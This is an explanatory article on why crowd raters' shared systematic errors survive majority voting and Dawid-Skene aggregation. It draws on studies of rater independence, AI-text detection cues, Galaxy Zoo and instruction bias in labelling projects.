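# Shared Systematic Errors Among Crowd Raters

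## What a shared rater error is and why more raters do not remove it

Crowd labelling means asking many people, usually online, to label items, for example by saying what a photograph shows, whether a post is offensive, or which of two chatbot answers is better. These raters may be paid or volunteers. They seldom have special training and all of them make mistakes, so projects usually collect several labels for each item and merge them into one. Machine learning depends heavily on these merged labels. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, a photograph collection on which researchers built much of modern computer vision, holds about 14 million labels from some 25,000 raters on the work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Companies also train chatbots on raters' preferences between answers.

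Merging labels helps to the extent that raters err in different directions. A shared systematic error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction on the same kind of item for a common reason, such as an instruction they all misread or a false belief most of them hold. Voting does not cancel such a mistake, and because the raters agree, the merged label looks more trustworthy than it is.

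### From item to label

In a labelling project, the requester, the person or company that wants the labels, first decides what form an answer may take. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how developers use human judgements to improve text-generating systems, lists several common forms, including a verdict of good or bad, a numerical score, and a ranking of several outputs. The requester then writes instructions that define the labels, often with a few worked examples, and designs the screen that shows the item and the answer buttons. The platform sends each item to several raters, who normally answer without seeing one another's labels. Most raters see only a fraction of the items, since having everyone label everything would cost too much. The last step, aggregation, merges the labels for each item into one, which users of the data generally treat as the truth.

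Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, describes a typical case from political science. Card and colleagues wanted to trace the tone of US congressional speeches on immigration over 140 years. At least two coders read each of 3,643 speech segments and marked it as favourable to immigration, neutral or hostile. Their agreement averaged about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A statistical model then inferred one label per segment, and a classifier trained on those labels reproduced them about 65% of the time. If the coders had all misread the idiom of the 1890s in the same way, their agreement would have gone up, and a classifier would have scored well by reproducing the misreading.

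Raters who never meet still see the same instructions, examples and interface. Many also share a language, country and age group, though no requester planned this.

### Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and the assumption behind both

Majority vote gives an item the label that most of its raters chose. It counts every rater equally, although some are careful and some click at random. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weigh raters without an answer key. They studied patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response is unknown. In their model, each rater has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry A(j, k) is the probability that the rater answers j when the true label is k. If a rater labels 30% of offensive posts harmless but almost never labels a harmless post offensive, A(harmless,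 offensive) is 0.3 and A(offensive, harmless) is nearly 0.

The matrices and the true labels must each be estimated from the other, so the algorithm alternates between them. It can start by treating the majority's labels as true and counting how often each rater gave each answer to the items in each class, which gives a first set of matrices. For each item, it then works out how probable each true label is by multiplying the label's overall frequency by the probabilities that the matrices assign to the answers received. A reliable rater's answer therefore affects the result more than an unreliable one's. The algorithm uses the new probabilities to update the matrices and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing much. In a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce, the method cut the share of wrong labels from 21.3% under majority vote to 12.0% on a set of bird photographs,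 and from 10.3% to 7.3% on a set of sentence pairs.

Both methods lean on conditional independence. Write t for the true label of an item and y₁, …, yₙ for the answers of its n raters. The assumption is that

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | t) = P(y₁ | t) × P(y₂ | t) × … × P(yₙ | t).

The assumption is that once the true label is known, one rater's answer carries no information about another's. Competent raters will still often agree, because each tends to give the true label. The assumption applies only to their errors.

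If raters err independently, a large crowd can be very accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues report that under the Dawid-Skene model with known confusion matrices, the chance of a wrong merged label falls exponentially with the number of raters. The idea goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proposed that if independent voters are each right somewhat more often than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 such voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.99999999987. They argue that no electorate is that reliable, so at least one of the premises must be false, and they blame the independence assumption.

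Raters can share errors even when they work alone and cannot influence each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007 that asks many economists, each in isolation, whether a recession is coming. All of them consult the same published figures, and if banks' balance sheets look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong together. Learning that one of them was wrong then raises the probability that the next one was too, which violates conditional independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other common causes of this kind, including a shared language, shared concepts, and surroundings such as noise or heat. Votes become independent again only if all these common causes are held fixed, and a formula that conditions only on the "true label" does not do that.

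Accurate raters do not guarantee independent errors either. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that the independence assumption concerns the errors that remain, however few. Raters who are right 95% of the time may all be wrong on the same 5%. Nakamura complains that the usual aggregation methods either lack guarantees for later analyses or rest on strong, untestable assumptions. That criticism is fair when only the crowd's answers are available. When there are also gold labels, which come from a more reliable source than the crowd, permutation tests can check whether raters' errors coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

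### Slips, habits and shared mistakes

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models the error in a label as the sum of three parts: a momentary part, a part specific to the rater, and a part specific to the item. These parts call for different remedies. The approach comes from survey research, where statisticians have long split a respondent's error into parts.

A rater makes a random slip when they know that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is but mark the claim as false because they are tired. Other raters would make the same slip only by coincidence, so a few more votes correct it. A rater who lacks medical knowledge and repeatedly marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false has a habit. Asking that rater again does not correct the error. Asking other raters helps, and over many items the Dawid-Skene model can estimate the habit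 from the rater's confusion matrix and discount it.

The part of an error that comes from the item affects everyone who labels it, but a difficult item does not always lead raters to the same wrong answer. A blurred photograph may scatter wrong answers over a dozen labels, in which case even a modest group of correct votes wins. When the photograph shows a wolf-like dog, the wrong answers concentrate on one label. Only this second case produces a shared systematic error in the sense used here. A confusion matrix cannot record it because the matrix holds one set of probabilities for all dogs, whether or not they look like wolves.

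Some later models relax the assumption that raters err independently. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one that sorts raters into groups whose answers are correlated, infers a single answer for each group, and then combines those answers. This helps when a mistake is confined to one group, such as raters who went through the same training. Neither stage corrects a mistake that all the groups share.

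### What correlation does to an average

With numerical ratings the loss is easy to calculate. Let n raters score an item, let each rater's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The average of the n scores then has variance

σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The last term shrinks as raters join, and ρσ² stays where it is. One can also ask how many independent raters would give an average of the same precision. Setting the expression equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives the effective number of raters:

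m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between raters' errors is ρ = 0.2, a hundred raters are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent ones. Ten raters are already equivalent to 3.6, and adding more can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, concluded more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the formula to AI models that serve as judges in place of people. The errors of its ten judges had a mean correlation of 0.206, so even a unanimous vote counted as only about 3.5 independent votes.

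The formula has conditions. It describes the variance of the raw average only if all raters have the same error variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out for the version that uses right-or-wrong errors. More seriously, it describes variance alone. Suppose that each rating is the sum of the truth, a constant b that is the same for every rater, and an individual error. The expected squared error of the average is then

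b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n,

and no n reduces b². Take a hundred raters who mark essays on a ten-point scale, all half a point too generous, with individual errors that are independent and have a standard deviation of one point. Their average has a standard error of 0.1 and is half a point too high. The effective number of raters is the full hundred, because correlation measures how errors move together around their mean, and a shift that is identical on every item does not move. A bias that affects only some items does show up in ρ, provided that someone has gold labels from which to compute the errors.

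### Five raters and some misleading items

Votes behave a little differently from averages, and an example with two possible labels brings this out. Five raters label each item, and each rater is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942.

Five mediocre raters together make one good one, which is the whole commercial case for crowd labelling.

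Now suppose one item in five is misleading, so that a rater has only a 20% chance of getting it right, and that the chance on the other items is 95%. A rater's average accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%, and the raters still answer each item independently. The majority is right 99.9% of the time on the ordinary items but only 5.8% of the time on the misleading ones, where each rater is likely to be wrong and the majority is even more likely to be. Overall, the majority is right 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 81.1% of the time, so the four extra raters improve accuracy by only about one percentage point.

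| Raters per item | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one item in five misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 80.2% |
| without limit | 100% | 80% |

Beyond three raters, the crowd becomes slightly less accurate, because additional raters barely help on the ordinary items and make a wrong majority more likely on the misleading ones. As the crowd grows, its accuracy approaches 80%, the share of items that are not misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove this for the general case, and one of their illustrations has the same proportions, with advisers who face easy problems 80% of the time and difficult ones 20%. They also show that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones if, roughly, raters encounter items on which they are 80% accurate at least as often as items on which they are 20% accurate,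 and likewise for every other pair of accuracies that add up to 100%. The example here breaks that condition, which explains the decline.

Shared errors also raise agreement. Two raters with independent errors give the same label with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but with misleading items in the mix the figure is 0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.86. Kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure, doubles from 0.36 to 0.72 if both labels are equally common. An analyst who saw the 0.86 and assumed conditional independence would infer that each rater is right about 92% of the time and the majority of five 99.6% of the time. All five raters agree on 68% of the items, and they are all wrong on nearly a tenth of those, compared with one in a thousand if their errors were independent. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with the help of AI judges, therefore treats both a correct label and a common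 bias as possible explanations for agreement while it gathers more evidence. The Dawid-Skene model would not correct the errors here, because the five raters are equally good and so receive equal weight. A requester who filtered raters by their agreement with the majority would penalise those who got the misleading items right.

The correlation between two raters' errors in this example is 0.56, so the five raters count as about 1.5 independent ones. That number does not determine how accurate the majority is. Suppose instead that raters are 95% accurate on half the items and 65% accurate on the other half. Their average accuracy is again 80%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.14, which caps the effective number of raters at about seven. But a majority of five is right 88% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as raters are added, because the typical rater is more likely to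 be right than wrong on every item. *Odds Law* (2026) states a theorem that the majority's error rate has a floor that no number of voters can remove if and only if shared circumstances can push the whole group's accuracy below one half. Otherwise, correlation only slows the approach to the truth. A requester therefore needs to know whether most raters are wrong on some items, which a single correlation does not show.

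Measured cases can be worse than the example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models judge 1,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time, even after allowing for hard items. The actual majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the rest. Dawid-Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy in any dataset Kohli tried, even with access to the correct answers. Human raters' errors may not be correlated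 in the same way as these models' errors. Kohli also defined the correct label as the majority vote of 100 human raters, so the study counts any mistake those raters shared as correct.

### When a shared judgement is an error

A judgement can be wrong only if there is a correct answer. Jury theorems require that this answer not depend on how the group votes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their controversial philosophical premise. A crowd label can meet this requirement in three ways. There may be a fact, such as the breed of a dog or the truth of a medical claim. There may be a stated definition. For example, if the guidelines count threats as toxic and swearing as acceptable, a crowd that marks every swear word as toxic is wrong by that definition, whatever its members think of swearing. Or the raters themselves would revise the judgement if they had the relevant information.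 Where none of these holds, the raters' agreement reflects a shared standpoint rather than a shared error.

Raters' standpoint can still make a dataset less useful. If raters from one country find blunt answers rude, they may report their own reactions accurately, but the labels will be a poor guide for users elsewhere. The problem is the choice of raters, so better instructions or closer attention will not fix it. The same labels are errors if the requester asks what people in general find rude, because that question has a factual answer, which an unrepresentative group of raters can get wrong.

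Requesters often leave definitions vague, which can lead raters to make the same error. Raters who all read an ambiguous instruction the same way are following it, as are raters who apply a poor definition exactly. Their labels may still be wrong about what the requester wanted to measure, and in those cases the instructions caused the error.

The remaining ground, whether raters would revise their own labels, is the hardest to apply, but Chew and colleagues come close to measuring it directly. They analysed 500 sentence pairs that four raters had labelled, each with a written explanation. Two months later the same raters judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were, and a label counted as an error if the rater who gave it now rejected it. Ambiguous items had odds of error about a third lower than other items on this measure, but about nine times higher on the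 usual measure, which counts departures from the consensus as errors. The ninefold figure is partly a product of the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of the labels themselves. Even so, the raters stood by many of the labels on these items that a majority standard would count as errors.

However, raters can stand by a mistaken judgement. Chew and colleagues warn that raters may agree consistently because they share a rule of thumb, such as trusting pairs of sentences that have many words in common, or because they learned from the same guidelines. A rater who lacks a piece of knowledge will probably still lack it two months later, so the test has to include the missing information before raters label the item again. For example, a rater who marked a quoted insult as abuse might then be shown the whole exchange, in which the writer was reporting what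 someone else had said. If the rater changes the label, the first label was an error. If the rater keeps it, the label reflects a view about quoting insults that many other raters may share.

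## Tests of error independence on tasks with known answers

With gold labels, researchers can check the independence assumption directly by looking at when raters go wrong. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, found that this had seldom been done. Researchers usually support a model of rater error by showing that an aggregation method built on it beats older methods on some test data, but that result may depend more on the choice of data than on the raters. Burrell and Schoenebeck reanalysed seven public datasets in which raters had chosen between two labels. They excluded another dataset because it had gold labels only for items on which the raters were unanimous, which left no disagreement to analyse.

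### Accuracy that depends on the true label

The first test checks whether raters are equally accurate on items of both true categories, for example on photographs with and without a certain kind of bird. Burrell and Schoenebeck computed the absolute difference between each rater's accuracy in the two categories, then took the median of these gaps over all raters. A rater who labelled few items will show some gap by luck, so they estimated the effect of luck by shuffling the true categories among the items 999 times, keeping the size of each category, and recomputing the median each time. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 medians, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one, so it cannot fall below 0.001.

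| Task | Raters | Items | Median accuracy gap | Typical gap after shuffling | Categories with unequally hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 83 | 1,000 | 0.382 | 0.100 | 1 of 2 |
| Relevance of web pages to a search | 722 | 3,267 | 0.364 | 0.166 | 2 of 2 |
| Whether one statement implies another | 164 | 800 | 0.138 | 0.088 | 1 of 2 |
| Order of two events | 76 | 462 | 0.085 | 0.061 | 0 of 2 |
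| Bird photographs | 39 | 108 | 0.408 | 0.058 | 2 of 2 |
| Genuine or posed smiles | 17 | 159 | 0.238 | 0.079 | 2 of 2 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 143 | 500 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 2 of 2 |

In five datasets the real median was larger than the median in any shuffle. The p-values for the other two were 0.006 (film reviews) and 0.020 (order of events). Burrell and Schoenebeck call the dependence practically as well as statistically significant. The claim of practical significance seems right for the birds, since shuffling accounts for very little of the gap there. It seems overstated for the film reviews, where shuffling accounts for most of the gap.

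The result rules out the simplest model of a rater, common in theoretical work, which assigns each person one probability of being right on every item. It does not rule out the Dawid-Skene model, whose confusion matrices hold separate probabilities for each true label. The gaps are absolute values, so they do not show that raters err in the same direction. One rater may be better at recognising the bird and another at recognising its absence.

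Raters' errors can be conditionally independent even when all raters find the same category harder. Suppose that every rater misses the bird in 40% of bird photographs, wrongly reports a bird in 5% of the others, and makes these errors independently within each category. If half the photographs show birds, any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.18 across the whole dataset and zero within each category. A correlation across all items is therefore no evidence against Dawid-Skene.

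### Items that are harder than others with the same label

The second test compares items within a category. Burrell and Schoenebeck sorted each category's items by the share of raters who got them right, split the list in half, and subtracted the average accuracy of the lower half from that of the upper half. Sorting produces a gap even if all the items are equally hard, so they again made 999 shuffles for comparison, this time reassigning the answers among the category's items. In ten of the 14 categories, the real gap was larger than in any shuffle. In one category of bird photographs, it was 0.266, against a typical 0.125 after shuffling. The four exceptions were both event-order categories, one tweet category, and one statement-pair category.

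Differences of this kind do break conditional independence. Let eᵢ be the probability that a rater errs on item i, the same for all raters, and let ē be its average over the category. If raters answer each item independently, the correlation between two raters' errors within the category is

ρ = Var(eᵢ) / [ē(1 − ē)].

Even if raters err independently on each item, their errors are positively correlated across items unless all the items are equally hard. This correlation does not stop a large majority from being right, as long as raters are more often right than wrong on every item.

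The shuffles mix the answers of good and bad raters, so an item that happened to go to careless people can look hard when it is not. Burrell and Schoenebeck acknowledge that without a model one cannot tell skilled raters from raters who had easy items. The bird photographs seem to avoid this problem, because the dataset has 4,212 answers, exactly 39 times 108, as it would if every rater had labelled every image.

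The authors question the size of the effect. The shuffled gaps varied so little that even a slight excess counted as significant. In one category of the web pages and one of the statement pairs, the real gap was less than 0.06 above the typical shuffled one, a difference they suggest "may not be very meaningful". They then compared how well Dawid-Skene fitted each dataset with how well a model from item response theory did, a theory psychologists developed for designing and scoring tests. This second model gives each rater an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the probability of a right answer rises with θ − b. Fitted separately to each category, it did better on the birds, smiles and film reviews. Dawid-Skene did better on the web pages, statement pairs and event order, and the two methods of comparison disagreed about the tweets. So in three or four of the seven datasets, a model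 that ignores differences between items within a category described the raters at least as well as one that includes them.

Raters' errors can be correlated because they have a common cause, such as a shared false belief, or only because some items are harder than others. In *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It*, Goldberg imagines judges who look for pets in photographs and see a child playing with chickens in a back garden. Most of them assume that a chicken cannot be a pet and give the same wrong answer. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) describes datasets in which all raters gave the same answer on some items and only 52% did on others. It attributes the resulting correlation to everyone making more errors on hard items. A near-even split between two answers looks like guesswork. The paper proposes treating items with more than 90% agreement as easy,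 but this rule could well classify the chicken photograph as easy even though most judges get it wrong.

With only two labels, all wrong answers to an item are the same, so the clearest sign of a misleading item is accuracy well below the one half expected from guessing. In the supplementary material to *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, Burrell and Schoenebeck looked for a similar sign in the bird photographs. They divided the raters into experts and non-experts by estimated accuracy and searched for "diabolical" items, which most non-experts got wrong and most experts got right. They found 27, a quarter of the dataset. The majority of all raters was still right on 17 of these and wrong on the other ten. This search would miss any image that most experts also got wrong. Burrell and Schoenebeck doubt that the finding matters much for aggregation, because this dataset has unusually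 many experts and its other raters were unusually weak. They did not investigate what in the photographs misled people.

### Misleading cues for AI-written text

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, traced a shared error to its cause. They collected real profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru, and trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that predate ChatGPT, to write similar ones. In six experiments, 4,600 people read profiles from a pool of 7,600 and judged on a five-point scale whether a person or an AI had written each one. In the three main experiments, they were right 50 to 52% of the time. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no difference, nor did telling some after each answer whether they were right.

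Although the raters could hardly recognise the true author, they agreed with each other more often than independent guessers would, with a kappa of 0.07. Their answers divided almost evenly between "human" and everything else, so two raters agreed about 54% of the time instead of 50%. This small excess cannot come from recognising the true author. Jakesch and colleagues therefore measured features of the texts and fitted two regressions, one predicting the raters' verdict and the other the real source. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was associated with a verdict of AI, or with actual AI authorship.

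| Feature of the profile | Odds ratio, judged AI | Odds ratio, actually AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.105 | 1.233 |
| Repetition | 1.083 | 1.470 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.048 | 0.851 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.042 | 0.666 |
| Long words | 1.034 | 0.783 |
| Contractions | 0.947 | 1.134 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.925 | no clear relation |
| Family words | 0.910 | no clear relation |

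Raters were right to treat nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing. But they took grammatical problems, rare word pairs and long words as signs of the wrong kind of author, and they took mentions of family as a sign of a human author, though the models mentioned family just as readily. The profiles contained enough evidence for more accurate judgments. A separate group of 1,300 raters marked profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical without having to judge whether a person or an AI wrote them. A rule that called a profile AI-written if at least one of its two or three raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the people who judged authorship directly.

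The last three experiments tested the explanation. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers on the earlier judgements and used them to pick the AI-written profiles most likely to pass as human. New raters judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, and profiles by actual humans only 51.7% of the time. Individual raters therefore recognised the selected profiles as AI-written about a third of the time. If all the profiles were equally convincing, a majority of five independent raters would do so only 22% of the time. The selection may have favoured qualities other than the listed cues, so the experiments are stronger evidence that raters' mistakes are predictable than that any one cue has an effect. The predictability is also modest, as the classifiers correctly predicted only about 58% of individual judgements.

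Later work with stronger models reports mixed accuracy. *Can Humans Tell?*, a 2026 study of AI-written news, collected 2,318 judgements of texts from six families of models and concluded that people cannot tell these texts from human writing. Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, extended the design of Jakesch and colleagues to relationship advice and had GPT-4 compete with human writers. When they averaged the ratings of three or four people per text, a human text scored higher for humanness than an AI text in roughly 83% of random pairings. The figure fell to 62% when the instructions asked writers to sound human, because GPT-4 became more convincing and the human writers did not. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, report below-chance accuracy among people who read transcripts of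 conversations, which guessing would not produce.

In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), first-person wording still predicted a verdict of "human" after the researchers had made the machine's texts more humanlike, although typing errors and length no longer predicted verdicts. Raters did slightly better than chance, so the cue may have been less misleading than it was for the profiles. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o. Without feedback, participants expected AI prose to be static and formal, were right 55.4% of the time, and did worst when they felt most certain. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time and relied less on such assumptions. Jakesch and colleagues had found no benefit from feedback, perhaps because their raters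 saw one text at a time and could not compare two. Experience may also matter. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that people who use language models daily for writing recognise AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, so a crowd of them would probably not share the profile readers' errors.

### Galaxies that most volunteers misclassify

Aggregation can correct a shared error if the features that cause it are measurable. *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz, 2015) showed this with Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify telescope images. In its data, 46,000 volunteers gave 2.5 million labels to 91,000 galaxies, classifying each as smooth, a disk or an artifact. The majority vote of 20 volunteers was wrong on 23% of the galaxies. Answering "disk" every time would have been almost as accurate, since 73%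 of the galaxies were disks. Astronomers had already linked the errors to three of the 52 measurements that software had extracted from the images, including galaxy size. Across most of the size range, majority votes classified too few galaxies as smooth.

Kamar and colleagues let the confusion matrix vary with these measurements. For a galaxy with true class c and measurements x, the probability that a volunteer gives answer j is

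P(j | c, x) = exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·x + bₖ),

where the weights w and constants b are specific to the class c. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent once both the true label and the measured features are fixed, which is a weaker assumption than the one behind Dawid-Skene. Their fullest model mixes this shared matrix with a personal one for each volunteer and relies more on the personal matrix for people who have labelled many galaxies. To learn which features mislead people, it needs gold labels for some of the items.

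In one run on 1,000 galaxies with at least 20 labels each, the model received gold labels for half and classified 94% of the rest correctly, compared with 76% for majority vote. It corrected three quarters of the majority's errors and introduced one new error. Raising the number of labels per galaxy from three to 20 improved majority vote by much less than switching to the model did, and it made Dawid-Skene less accurate. Kamar and colleagues attribute this decline to models too simple to represent the data.

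The gain is partly due to how the gold labels were made. Astronomers produced them by correcting the volunteers' votes with their own procedure, which accounted for the features they had found to be misleading. The model was given the same features but not the form of the procedure, so it had to rediscover much of that correction. The method could not correct the votes on a task where nobody has measured the misleading feature or anything closely related to it.

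## Instructions and worked examples that pull raters the same way

The Galaxy Zoo volunteers made the same mistakes because of how the galaxies looked. In other projects, the requester's instructions cause the shared error, because every rater reads them. Suppose a requester wants raters to flag threats. If the definition does not mention song lyrics, raters must decide whether a violent lyric counts, and most may decide alike. If the only worked example is a threat of violence, they may overlook a threat to publish someone's private photographs. They will also flag more borderline posts if asked whether a post "could be" a threat than if asked whether it "is" one.

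Raters can also misread instructions in the same way. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, asked students to label the opinions that German restaurant reviews expressed about food, service, ambience and price, and to leave out any aspect that a sentence did not mention. Two students instead marked unmentioned aspects as "neutral", an understandable label for a sentence with no opinion about the price. Three students labelled each batch and the majority decided, so two who made this mistake on the same batch would outvote a third who followed the instructions.

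### Examples that writers copy

The most detailed measurements of copying come from crowd workers who wrote items instead of rating them. For SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to identify the category from the written sentence alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common category. The sentences contained giveaway words, which the researchers call annotation artifacts. "Outdoors" and "animal" were typical of true sentences, and "nobody" and "sleeping" of false ones.

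Some artifacts match the one example in the workers' instructions, which paired a caption about two dogs running through a field with the true sentence "There are animals outdoors". But the false sentence in that example contained no negation, so the workers' habit of writing "nobody" in false sentences must have another source.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether language models learn the habits of individual writers. On a set of science questions by 84 writers, a model was up to 23 percentage points less accurate on questions by writers absent from its training data than on a random selection. The effect was weak in a much larger dataset with 380 writers. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for training and test data. This exposes habits that differ between writers, but not habits that all the writers picked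 up from the same instructions.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for such common habits, which they call instruction bias, in 14 language benchmarks. They read the examples in each benchmark's instructions, picked out the most frequent word pattern, and searched for it in the items that workers had written. On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples followed the dominant pattern, and so did 60.5% of the collected items. The averages hide a good deal of variation:

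| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Instruction examples | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (durations) | "How long did …" | 100% | – | 87.6% |
| CosmosQA | "What is …" | 87.5% | 45.1% | 38.4% |
| DROP | "How many yards …" | 70% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the name …" | 36.4% | 57% | 60% |
| ROPES | "Which is …" | 42.9% | 74.1% | 20.7% |

Workers could have produced these figures without copying the examples. "How long" is the natural way to ask about a duration, and a requester might choose it as an example for that reason. To test this, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students in language processing write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. With examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without. For "What is the name", the shares were 32% and 8%. The examples had an effect,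 but more than half of the "how long" questions would probably have appeared anyway. Ten students writing five questions per task are too few to measure how large the effect is among crowd workers.

Models did worse on items outside the pattern. When Parmar and colleagues trained small models only on items that followed it, the average score over seven benchmarks was 55.9 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. Training on all the items narrowed the gap, with averages of 56.4 and 52.4. Larger models had smaller gaps. Items outside the pattern may be harder, but that does not explain the result for DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers. There the score outside the pattern was 31.8 after training on patterned items alone and 78.9 after training on all items, slightly higher than the score on patterned items.

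These writers were not rating anything, and a question that begins with "how long" can have a correct answer. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts skew the collection as a whole without making any particular item wrong. We therefore can't use the 60% figure to estimate how many labels a bad example would spoil. Raters probably do use examples as these writers did, as a guide to what the requester wants.

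Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 864 people mark surgical instruments in 14,040 images for which reference answers existed. Some received short written instructions, some received longer ones that described unusual cases, and some received the longer ones with pictures. The longer text alone did not help. Adding pictures reduced severe errors, meaning answers that scored zero against the reference, by 14% to 52% at the five labelling providers, mainly on difficult images. Good examples can therefore prevent mistakes that written instructions alone do not. A misleading example might do as much harm, but the study did not test one.

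### Questions and definitions that move the labels

In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of asking workers how neighbouring sentences are related, such as whether one states a result of the other or contrasts with it. In the first design, workers inserted a linking phrase such as "as a result". In the second, they used a set opening such as "What is the result of" to turn one sentence into a question that the other sentence answered. The researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same labels and compared them on 1,200 sentence pairs, with ten workers per pair in each design.

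The two designs shared at least one label for 88% of the pairs, but each produced some labels too often. About 600 pairs also had reference labels from trained annotators. Among these, the linking-phrase design added "result" 187 times when it was not in the reference, compared with 110 times for the question design. The question design added "contrast" 84 times, compared with 39 for the linking-phrase design. The extra "result" labels arose partly because the instructions did not say that the label had to connect the two sentences as wholes, and workers inserted "as a result" where it described a link within one sentence. The question design led to a different error. Most workers who labelled a sentence about a man leaving his house wrote "After what he left the house?", which reversed the order of events, when they apparently meant to ask what he did next.

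Some of the extra labels may be defensible, since a sentence pair can have several valid readings and the reference often lists only one. The two designs also used separate groups of workers and different screens, so the wording of the instructions does not account for the whole difference. In parliamentary speeches, many workers contributed to the surplus of "result" labels, so a few eccentric raters are unlikely to explain it. But Pyatkin and colleagues judged those labels closer to the official scheme than the ones from the question design. A difference between two designs shows that at least one influenced the raters, but not which one led them into error.

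Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that wording can also change how readily raters apply a label. They asked one group whether the clothes in a photograph had any of three features, such as high skin exposure, and another group whether the clothes broke a dress code that prohibited those features. They did the same with school meals, pets and online comments, using 2,000 items in each setting and 20 raters per item for each question. They counted a violation if a rater reported any prohibited feature.

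Raters who were asked about features produced more violations than raters who judged the rule, although the two questions should logically produce equal numbers. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than eight for clothes and comments. Part of it could come from the counting rule, since three questions give three chances of a stray "yes". However, the raters who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" could harm someone. If the share of raters calling an item a violation fell by 20 percentage points on every item, the majority label would change on all items where that share had been between 50% and 70%.

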